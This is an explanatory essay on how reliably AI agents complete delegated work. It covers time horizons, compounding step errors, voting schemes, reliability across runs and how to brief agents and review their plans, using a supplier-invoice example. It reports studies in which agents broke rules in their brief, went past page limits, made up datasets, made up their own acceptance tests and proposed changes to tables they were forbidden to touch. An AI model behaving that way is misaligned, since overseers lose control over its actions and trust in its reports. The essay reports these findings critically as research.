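How far ahead Anthropic is remains contested. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report which found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.) *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward) observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to climb faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, but that Anthropic's are now rising faster than OpenAI's. If so, comparing OpenAI's internal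 data with the frontier means comparing work done at OpenAI with Anthropic's models.

Grendel1209 (2026) takes the opposite view in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI's models are not that far behind, so if AI had really doubled the pace at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI. At OpenAI, use of coding agents has risen by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost leveled off. The Remote Labor Index compares the companies' agents more directly, by giving them the same projects. Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6 Astra on this index, but Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 is not. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's staff get better results from agents than OpenAI's do, because Anthropic has not published success rates like OpenAI's and METR had to redact some of the evidence in its report.

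People sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in another team's system or an analysis of data that don't exist. METR's tasks are meant to be solvable, but in real work these impossible requests limit the success rate, however good the agent is.

Suppose that 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a shallow curve (β = 0.6) reaches 94% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Without the impossible tasks, its 80% horizon would be 2.7 hours. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore produce an 80% horizon as short as OpenAI's. It would also help explain why that horizon hardly grew, since better agents would still fail those tasks.

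But the same 15% would lower the model's 50% horizon only from 27 hours to 15, while the horizon for OpenAI's tasks is 2.2 hours. Impossibility also can't account for the tasks that agents finished after an intervention, since those were clearly possible. Something else must be making delegated work harder, at least at 50% success.

One possible explanation is how OpenAI counts help. It doesn't count a task as an unaided success if the researcher intervened, even if only to supply a password or because they changed their mind about the format. METR's tasks are self-contained, so an agent has little to ask about. The two may also measure hours differently. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take an experienced researcher, a task it rates at 4 hours might take a full day for the newcomers METR times.

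The other candidate is the work itself. Companies train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed. Newsroom America reports that this works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well where success is vague or slow to show. Models have therefore had the best training on the checkable tasks that are convenient for a test.

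The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep the "interstitial" work, the hard-to-formalize parts between tasks, even once AI can do anything that someone has specified. METR's test designers do this work in advance, but a delegated project often still includes it, so the agent has to do it and may get it wrong.

The kind of work could matter a lot. In OpenAI's own data, the drop from 79% for monitoring runs to 25% for serving code is as large as the drop that a fortyfold increase in human time would produce on a curve as shallow as October's. Both figures come from the same company and the same classifier. If even part of the drop comes from the kind of work, then differences in the work could explain the gap between tests and offices.

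The matched ratios remove differences between companies, and the data also show that impossible tasks are not the only cause. But the data can't show how much of the rest comes from trivial interventions, different ideas of what counts as an hour's work, or harder work. To find out, OpenAI would have to give skilled people a sample of the same assignments, with the same instructions and nobody to ask. Tasks that these people couldn't finish either would count as impossible or badly specified, and the times they took would replace the classifier's estimates.

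### A reference figure for the invoice project

The finance manager doesn't have to wait for that experiment. For planning, the cause of the gap matters less than whether the invoice project resembles a test task or an ordinary assignment, and the manager can usually tell by looking at what the agent will receive and who will judge the result. The human time then gives a starting figure:

| The project | Where to start | For 4 hours of human time |
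|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent needs is in the folder, and a program could score the result | METR's curve | 75% to 90% |
| Ordinary work with a clear outcome, and nobody available to help | OpenAI's unaided rates | About 40% |
| The same work, with someone who answers questions and corrects mistakes | OpenAI's unaided rates, plus successes with help | Perhaps 60% to 80% |
| A finished product that has to match a professional's | Remote Labor Index | About 20% to 40%, depending on the agent |

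The third row is the least certain. It assumes that a third to a half of successes need help, somewhat less than OpenAI found for 4-to-8-hour tasks up to July, because agents have improved since then. The last row comes from projects that are probably longer than four hours, so it may be too low for a job of this size.

The invoice project belongs in the second row if the manager hands it off on Friday and reads the memo on Monday. Four hours is the boundary between OpenAI's two bands, so the figure falls between 35% and 46%.

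The kind of work should then move the estimate up or down. Most of the 12 steps are copying, cleaning and arithmetic, with results that are easy to check. They are more like monitoring a training run than writing serving code, so there is reason to hope for better than 40%. But OpenAI's researchers have had months of daily practice at delegating, and the manager may have had none, which could lower the figure. The size of either adjustment is unknown, so 40% is a fair place to start for a manager who plans to be away. The third row fits a manager who can spare a few minutes to find the missing invoice and explain the product names.

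## Working out how errors add up over the steps

The 40% estimate for the invoice project treats the job as one unit. To improve on it, the manager needs to know how the outcome depends on each of the 12 steps, because a person can check a step, simplify it or take it back from the agent.

### The compounding formula

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that a mistake in one step doesn't change the odds in the next, and that any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n steps right is p^n.

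| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 12 steps (invoice project) | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 69% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 89% | 82% |

If the agent gets each step right 97% of the time, it makes a mistake about once in 33 steps, but it hands back a wrong memo in three projects out of ten. The 40% estimate corresponds to a success rate of about 93% per step, and a 90% chance of finishing would require about 99%. Watching an agent do two or three steps is not enough to tell which of those two rates it has.

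The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Solving p^n = s for n gives the number of steps an agent can do with an overall success rate of s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of completing 13 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy, that rises to 69 steps, and at 99.5% to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this calculation that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on such a test, but it doubles the length of project an agent can finish with the same chance of success.

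Agents and people also catch mistakes. If they find and fix a share c of the errors before the next step uses the result, the success rate per step becomes:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

If p is 95% and c is 80%, this comes to 99%, which raises the chance of finishing 20 steps from 36% to 82%. With the same c, the invoice project's chance of finishing, at 97% per step, would rise from 69% to 93%.

Step 3 of the invoice project is a repair of this kind. Comparing the table with the invoice totals will expose a misread price but not a missing invoice, because its lines and its total are both absent. So c can be high for arithmetic errors and zero for missing material in the same project. The formula also ignores any new errors that a correction introduces.

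Steps also differ in how likely they are to fail. Suppose that 11 of the 12 steps succeed 99% of the time, but matching the item names succeeds only 75% of the time because the agent doesn't know the products. The project then succeeds 67% of the time, about the same as if every step succeeded 97% of the time. A manager with only ten minutes for review would gain the most by checking the matching step. Catching 80% of the errors there would raise the project's success rate to 85%, while catching 80% of the errors in any other single step would add less than one percentage point.

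### Failure rates per hour

People divide the same work into different numbers of steps, which is awkward for a formula that counts them. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by assuming that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same pattern, so each agent gets a half-life, h, which equals its 50% time horizon:

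chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A half-life also converts published time horizons into success rates per step. Steps in the invoice project average 20 minutes. For a step of that length, the one-hour horizon of early 2025 corresponds to 79% success, and the 27-hour horizon that METR now reports for the best public models corresponds to 99.1%. The 2.2-hour horizon on work that OpenAI's researchers delegated corresponds to 90%, so the error rate per step is roughly twelve times as high on these real assignments as on METR's tests.

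Ord's formula makes a prediction that METR's data can test. Setting the chance of success to 80% and solving for t gives:

t / h = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. If three stretches of work each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 15 and 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A year later, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly 0.09. Some of that difference comes from the analysis. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and so changed the ratio too. But even without Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks, its ratio would be only about 0.25.

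A ratio below 0.322 means that success falls more gradually with length than a half-life implies, so the half-life overestimates success on short projects and underestimates it on long ones. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, Ord's formula gives the 4-hour invoice project a 90% chance of success, while METR's curves give it 76% to 87%. For a 54-hour task, Ord's formula gives 25% and METR's curves give 33% to 40%.

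### Whether agents get safer as they go

One explanation for the gradual fall is that agents fail mostly near the start of a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out. The curve has an extra number, κ, that equals 1 if the risk of failure is constant and is lower if the risk declines. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton took the figure for people as a sign that those who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later. Because of this result, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

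The failure rate across a set of projects can drop over time even if no project becomes safer as it goes on, so the data don't support advising managers to watch the first hour closely and then relax. Suppose that half of all projects have a half-life of one hour, half have a half-life of 100 hours, and the risk within each project never changes. After several hours, most projects of the first kind have failed and nearly all the survivors are of the second kind, so the failure rate across the whole set has dropped.

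Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant risks could have produced METR's curve exactly. A mixture in which the risk rises during every task could also have produced it. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which mixture did, because each task in METR's set has only one length.

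Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's, with each doing better on seven models. But the two curves diverge at high reliability, where, according to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's. Because the curves differ this much, anyone who needs 99% reliability on a kind of project will have to measure it on projects of that kind.

### Execution when the plan is given

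Experiments that record every step can show directly whether p stays constant. Sinha and colleagues designed one that required no planning or knowledge from the models. They supplied a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the test had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%, so accuracy on each turn was falling as the task went on.

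Either the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes already in it might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly always right, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. This may be because language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums plausibly continues with another.

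An early mistake makes later ones more likely, so errors add up faster than they would if each step were independent. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Removing earlier turns from the model's input reduced it, as did having the model reason before each answer. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the answers in their history were correct or entirely wrong.

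Reasoning also let the models do much more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps.

All of these models date from 2025. The leading agents of 2026 reason before they act, so we can't infer much about them from the steep decline within 15 turns. But GPT-5 was already almost perfect at simple steps in September 2025, when its horizon on METR's tasks was only a little over two hours, so slips in routine execution can't have been what limited it. Its limits were more likely in planning and factual knowledge, and this experiment supplied the models with both the plan and the facts.

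Longer tasks can also lead to more errors per step when a model uses reasoning. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model with reasoning turned on, chains of 24 sums in which each result feeds into the next. The model also got chains of 48 sums that began with the same 24. In the first experiment, it got the 24 sums right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when they were the first half of a longer one.

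If p were constant, the chance of getting all 48 sums right would be about 87% squared, or 76%. By Zhao's figures, it was at most 22%. A later experiment traced most of the drop on the first 24 sums to the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop, and longer lists accounted for about half of it. Larger models may be less affected, but it is easy to give an agent only the data it needs for each step. An agent matching product names, for example, doesn't need to be given all 47 invoices.

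### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took that remedy to its extreme. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error per 1,000 moves, the chance of a perfect run, written as a decimal, would begin with more than 450 zeros after the point.

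They gave each move to a fresh agent, which saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Several agents answered the same question, and the system accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every alternative. If a single answer is right with probability p and a lead of k votes decides, the accepted move is right with a probability of at least:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

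For p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes leaves about one error in a million moves, which gives only a 35% chance of a perfect run. A lead of three leaves about one in a billion, which raises the chance to 99.9%. The system also threw away answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were more often wrong. It finished the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model.

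Voting works only if the agents make different mistakes. Most moves needed three votes, but one took 18 rounds because the agents kept making the same error. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly because it made these shared errors rarer.

The method also works only if someone knows the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and every move had one right answer that a program could match exactly. Few business projects are like that throughout, but parts of them are. Three agents could read each of the nine scanned invoices, and the system could flag any price on which they disagreed. Voting wouldn't find the missing invoice, because the agents would all agree on 47 if nobody had told them to expect 48.

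### Where longer tasks break down

The number of steps means different things in different kinds of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built tasks that grow one subtask at a time in four settings: websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated robot. They collected more than 3,100 runs and plotted success against the number of subtasks for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

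The success rate on web tasks collapsed after very few subtasks, and the rate on robot tasks also fell steeply from the start. Success rates on database and operating-system tasks stayed higher for longer. These differences partly reflect the size of a subtask, since a single web subtask can involve many clicks. In one example, finding and buying a pair of headphones takes at least eight actions.

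Under the compounding formula, the success rate falls by the most percentage points in the first few steps and then levels off. The measured curves tended to hold fairly steady and then drop sharply. Errors that stay dormant can produce that shape, which a constant chance of error cannot. In one database example, an agent builds an early table without filtering out deleted records, and every later analysis reuses the table. In another, the user says never to touch the payment tables, and much later the agent proposes a change to them, although the instruction is still in its context.

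Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, and its classifications agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40. Poor division of the work into parts, limited memory and forgotten instructions accounted for a substantial share of the failures. Both agents in the curves are 2025 models, and GPT-5-mini was a budget model even then. Current agents surely get further before they fail, but it is unclear whether the drop is still as sudden. METR's tasks don't settle this, because they differ in more than length.

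Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reach a broader version of the same conclusion from a survey of 1,547 papers. They call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline that helps people notice when something else is going on. They see instead that long runs tend to end either fine or badly derailed, and that nobody can yet predict well which.

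In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly connected to the agent's memory filling up.

The difference affects how people review the work. At 97% per step, 31% of invoice projects fail, and the compounding formula implies that 84% of those failures contain exactly one wrong step. A memo with one wrong step looks good and is nearly right, so the reviewer has to search for the error, but fixing it is quick. A derailed project has many errors, so it is easier to spot, but it may need redoing from the point where it went wrong, which is one reason to save the work at checkpoints.

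The formula is still useful if readers treat p as a rough average and not a property of the agent. It correctly shows that longer projects need steps that fail far less often, and that fixing the weakest step helps most. It is least reliable for predicting what happens when a project doubles in length, because p may fall.

### Succeeding every time

A manager who wants the supplier comparison every quarter needs four good memos a year, and the agent's average success rate isn't enough to work out how likely that is. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of four successes in a row is 24%. If the agent always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the chance of four good memos is 70%.

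Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed "pass^k" and the chance that *at least one* succeeds "pass@k". For four independent runs, each with a 70% chance of success, pass@k is 99%. A vendor can truthfully advertise that figure, but it is useful only to a buyer who can identify a successful run.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency by running 15 models five times on each task. The models range from GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026). The tasks came from GAIA, which tests general assistants on research and file handling, and τ-bench, in which agents handle airline customers' requests. For each task, the researchers calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a high score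 doesn't mean that an agent succeeds.

Consistency was low for all the models, which often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a score that covers consistency as well as how well agents cope with disturbances and judge their own work. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

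This seems to conflict with METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so many are far too easy or far too hard for any given agent, which tends to pass or fail them every time. A benchmark with more tasks near the limit of what an agent can do will show more variation, and the ambitious projects people delegate are near that limit too.

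METR's runs also give a rough estimate of how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed consistently. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the horizon for a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a 50% chance of succeeding in one. If the runs were independent, it would be 5 to 16 times shorter, depending on the steepness of METR's curve. For a model with a one-run horizon of 27 hours, the measured ratio gives a four-run horizon of between 11 and 12 hours. So a manager can expect some good agents to repeat a success, especially on a project well within their reach.

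That expectation holds only if the task stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, and many models did noticeably worse, although most of them handled tool failures and changes in data format well. Next quarter's instructions should therefore repeat this quarter's word for word, with only the dates changed. Even then, the invoices will be new, and some may be missing from the folder.

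An agent's own confidence is only partly useful for finding the bad run. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they are right on average, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at giving lower confidence to their wrong answers. If an agent reports 90% confidence in each of ten memos, it may well be right about nine of them, but the manager can't tell from those scores which one to reread.

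## Setting the goal and checking the agent's plan

A manager who intends to reuse the same instructions every quarter has good reason to spend half an hour on the first version. Mistakes are also easiest to fix at this stage, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. If the agent writes out its plan before starting, the manager gets a second chance to catch them.

### What to put in the brief

"Compare our suppliers and tell me which to keep" is a complete instruction for an employee who knows why the manager is asking, where the invoices are and that nobody should tell the suppliers about the comparison, but an agent may know none of this. The table shows a full brief for the invoice project alongside the errors that the one-line version can lead to.

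| Part | Full brief | What the one-line brief invites |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A one-page memo naming a main supplier and a backup, with the price table behind it | A ten-page comparison with no recommendation |
| Purpose | The manager will sign a one-year contract in January, so the latest prices count most | A ranking by yearly average, which hides a price rise in December |
| Sources | The invoice folder, which should hold 48 files (12 per supplier), and the warehouse's product list | An analysis of whatever is in the folder, topped up with prices from a website |
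| Limits | Two hours of running time and $40 of model use | A whole weekend spent on one unreadable scan |
| Not to be changed | The original files. The agent works on copies, and doesn't write to suppliers or place orders | A reorganized archive, or an e-mail that tells a supplier it may lose the contract |
| Missing information | Search the mailbox, then ask the manager. After an hour without an answer, continue and report the gap in the memo's first paragraph | A silent guess |
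| Acceptance criteria | The five conditions below | A memo that reads well and that nobody can check |

Stating the purpose in the brief lets the agent settle questions that nobody foresaw, such as how much weight to give December. The purpose is easy to leave out because the person writing the brief already knows it.

Acceptance criteria are most useful when each one names two things to compare. For this project, they could be:

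- The table covers all 48 invoices, or the memo names each missing one and explains how it could change the recommendation.
- The lines of each invoice add up to its printed total.
- Every match between differently named items appears in the warehouse's product list, or in a separate list for the manager to confirm.
- All prices are per single box or roll, after delivery charges and discounts.
- The memo recommends a switch only if it would save at least 3% a year.

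Agents don't always follow the rules in their brief. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper of its own. The agents broke rules on how long to explore before writing, how often to get reviews from AI tools and how long the paper could be. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the limit of nine.

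An e-mail to a supplier can't be taken back the way an extra page can be cut, so anything the agent must not do belongs in the harness's permissions as well as in the brief. If the agent can only read the invoice folder and has no tool for sending mail, the manager doesn't have to rely on its memory of the rules.

### A whole plan first, or one step at a time

The person delegating can ask for a whole plan before any work starts or let the agent decide each step as it goes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) explains that planning first shows people how the agent plans to do the entire task and makes it easier for them to step in later. It also lets them reject a bad approach before the agent carries it out.

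The weakness of planning first is that the agent has the least information at that point. For example, an agent that hasn't opened a folder of invoices can't plan for nine of them being scans or for one being missing.

An agent that works step by step relies only on its basic loop, and the best-known version of that loop is called ReAct. The agent adapts well to surprises, but there is no written plan for anyone to approve. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the record of past actions keeps growing and can bury the evidence or constraints that matter.

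Planning first suits work whose steps are mostly known, or that includes costly or irreversible actions. Going step by step suits debugging and open-ended searches, where each result determines what to try next. Many projects include both kinds of work. In the invoice project, the agent could look through the folder for a few minutes without changing anything, write the 12-step plan, and then decide for itself how to carry out each step. The manager needs to approve the rule for matching item names, but not the code that reads a PDF.

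Some plans will need to change once work starts. Wan and colleagues distinguish local errors from dead ends. If a search returns nothing because the query was too narrow, the agent should adjust the query and keep the plan. If an online service has shut down for good, the agent should find another source instead of trying the same one again. An agent can err by abandoning a sound plan after a small setback or by sticking to one that can't work.

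In the COMPASS tests, single agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 models mostly erred by sticking with an approach they should have reconsidered. COMPASS adds a second agent that watches for loops and misused tools, and a third that keeps the record of the work short. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, this raised accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 16.8% to 35.4%. But a single agent with its own tools for reflecting on its progress and trimming its record reached 29.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from reflecting and keeping the record short, which a user can ask any agent to do, rather than from using separate agents.

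Those models are now old, but Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar in 2026. One of their two agents planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours of exploration. The first method gave some positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

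It may help for the plan to state when the agent should replan. In the invoice project, if the agent finds that nine invoices are scans, it can add text recognition without asking. But if it finds that the four suppliers have only three items in common, ranking them on shared items would give a weak answer. The agent should then stop and come back with a new plan, because the manager may prefer to ask a different question.

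### How good agents' plans are

For several years, the standard answer was that language models couldn't plan. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued this in 2023 using formal planning problems, which list the starting situation, the allowed actions and the goal. In Blocksworld, for example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The researchers concluded that models' "ability to generate executable plans autonomously is rather limited". They also built PlanBench, a benchmark that many later studies used. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), Stechly and colleagues later found that models were also bad at correcting their own plans.

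That conclusion is out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, and have since added results for newer models. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than 1,000 moves, while those in PlanBench have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 moves. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

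| Solver | Problems solved, of 360 | With meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

A classical planner is a program written to search for valid sequences of actions. The last column shows results for versions in which random strings replaced all the names, so that a model couldn't rely on the meaning of words like "truck" or "block". Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems in these versions. Its traces suggest that it still recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, but it solved only seven fewer problems in the four it didn't recognize.

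Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain with repetitive actions, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where the best planner solved 34. Overall, it failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. The checking program caught all 115 failures, but few offices have a similar program.

These results are good evidence that strong models can put many steps in a workable order. They are weaker evidence about business plans, because a formal problem like Blocksworld lists every object and rule, while a business project may depend on an invoice that is missing from the folder.

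### Choosing the next step: TasteVal

In research, and in much other work, the best next step depends on what the last one showed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose that next step, separately from how well they write code. The model under test, called the Researcher, described experiments and interpreted the results. A second agent, the Coder, wrote and ran the code. The Coder always used Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model was the Researcher. The eight tasks were open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

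Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or reading the results. At least two attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. The main measure was:

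compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model with that multiplier would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

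This is a strong result because the models were compared with the best of several specialists, but it measures speed more than quality. The quality of the final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate hasn't increased. The models also succeeded without inventing methods. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, though neither did any of the experts'.

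Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A supplier comparison can fail the same way if the agent treats a 1% price difference as a reason to switch, so the full brief has a 3% threshold.

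TasteVal also comes closest to testing acceptance criteria. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the model only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. But in almost every run the models made up their own test, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. An agent that doesn't know how someone will judge its work will probably choose its own standard, and the person may not find out what that standard was until the end.

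### Plans whose results come late

Scoring in TasteVal typically takes less than ten minutes, so a poor choice of experiment soon shows in the scores. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no such feedback. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The difference between the models doesn't explain this. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best experts (although the interval runs from 0.45 to 1.78). The researchers found the agents' hypotheses similar to their own first ideas, and the agents did all the engineering without help. But the agents misjudged how much evidence was enough. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, some of which they had made up.

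The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But a rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different harness, produced nearly all the same faults. Other tests of judgment on work with slow feedback gave similar results. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced AI safety researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model did little better than chance. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff likewise judged none of the AI-designed evaluations to be useful.

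A person checking a plan should judge each step more by how quickly a mistake would show than by how difficult the step looks. An agent can choose its own way to read the invoices, because a bad choice will show up in the totals within minutes. But the manager may not know until next winter whether it was right to leave a supplier, so they should decide in advance what evidence would justify leaving, rather than let the agent set that standard in its plan.

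### What happens when people review plans

People often miss faults in an agent's plan, according to a study by He and colleagues. The researchers recruited people online to work with a GPT-3.5 agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting alarms, and analyzed results from 248 participants. The agent wrote correct plans for three tasks and flawed plans for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to accept them as written.

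Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. It helped on one task, where the plan combined two currency trades in one step and the agent would carry out only one. Editing raised the share of people who got both trades done from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the three tasks where the plan was already perfect, editing made it worse on average. Among people who couldn't intervene later, the success rate for setting alarms fell from 95% to 75%.

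He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Their figures imply that, among participants who couldn't edit the plans, trust was about 87% for both flawed and correct plans. Trust therefore showed almost nothing about whether a plan was right. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical layout made them look reliable. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

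The trust figures slightly overstate how badly participants judged the plans. The flawed plan for the credit card task led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent ran it without human involvement, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The currency task is clearer evidence of misplaced trust, because 80% to 89% of people trusted the unedited plan even though it never worked and the tutorial had explained the rule it broke.

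Current agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, and a finance manager knows more about the company's suppliers than an online participant knows about a made-up bank account. But better plans aren't necessarily easier to review, because the remaining faults are rarer and just as neatly presented. The damage that edits did to good plans suggests that reviewers should change a plan only after naming what is wrong with it.

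It can also help to try a plan before approving it. One participant wanted to alternate between planning and testing, and He and colleagues suggest letting the agent simulate the whole task so that people can see the result of each step. The finance manager could have the agent run its plan on two invoices from each supplier, including one or two scanned ones, and look at the resulting table. Anyone who knows the products can spot a row of wrong prices there more easily than they can predict the error from reading the plan.

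### Five questions for a plan

Suppose that the agent sends the manager this plan for the invoice project:

1. Read all the invoices in the folder.
2. Delete duplicate files.
3. Copy items, quantities and prices into one table.
4. Average each item's price by supplier.
5. Convert the prices to common units.
6. Match items that have similar names.
7. Add delivery charges and discounts.
8. Chart the price changes over the year.
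9. Rank the suppliers on shared items.
10. Estimate the yearly saving from switching.
11. Write a one-page memo.
12. Check that the memo is accurate.

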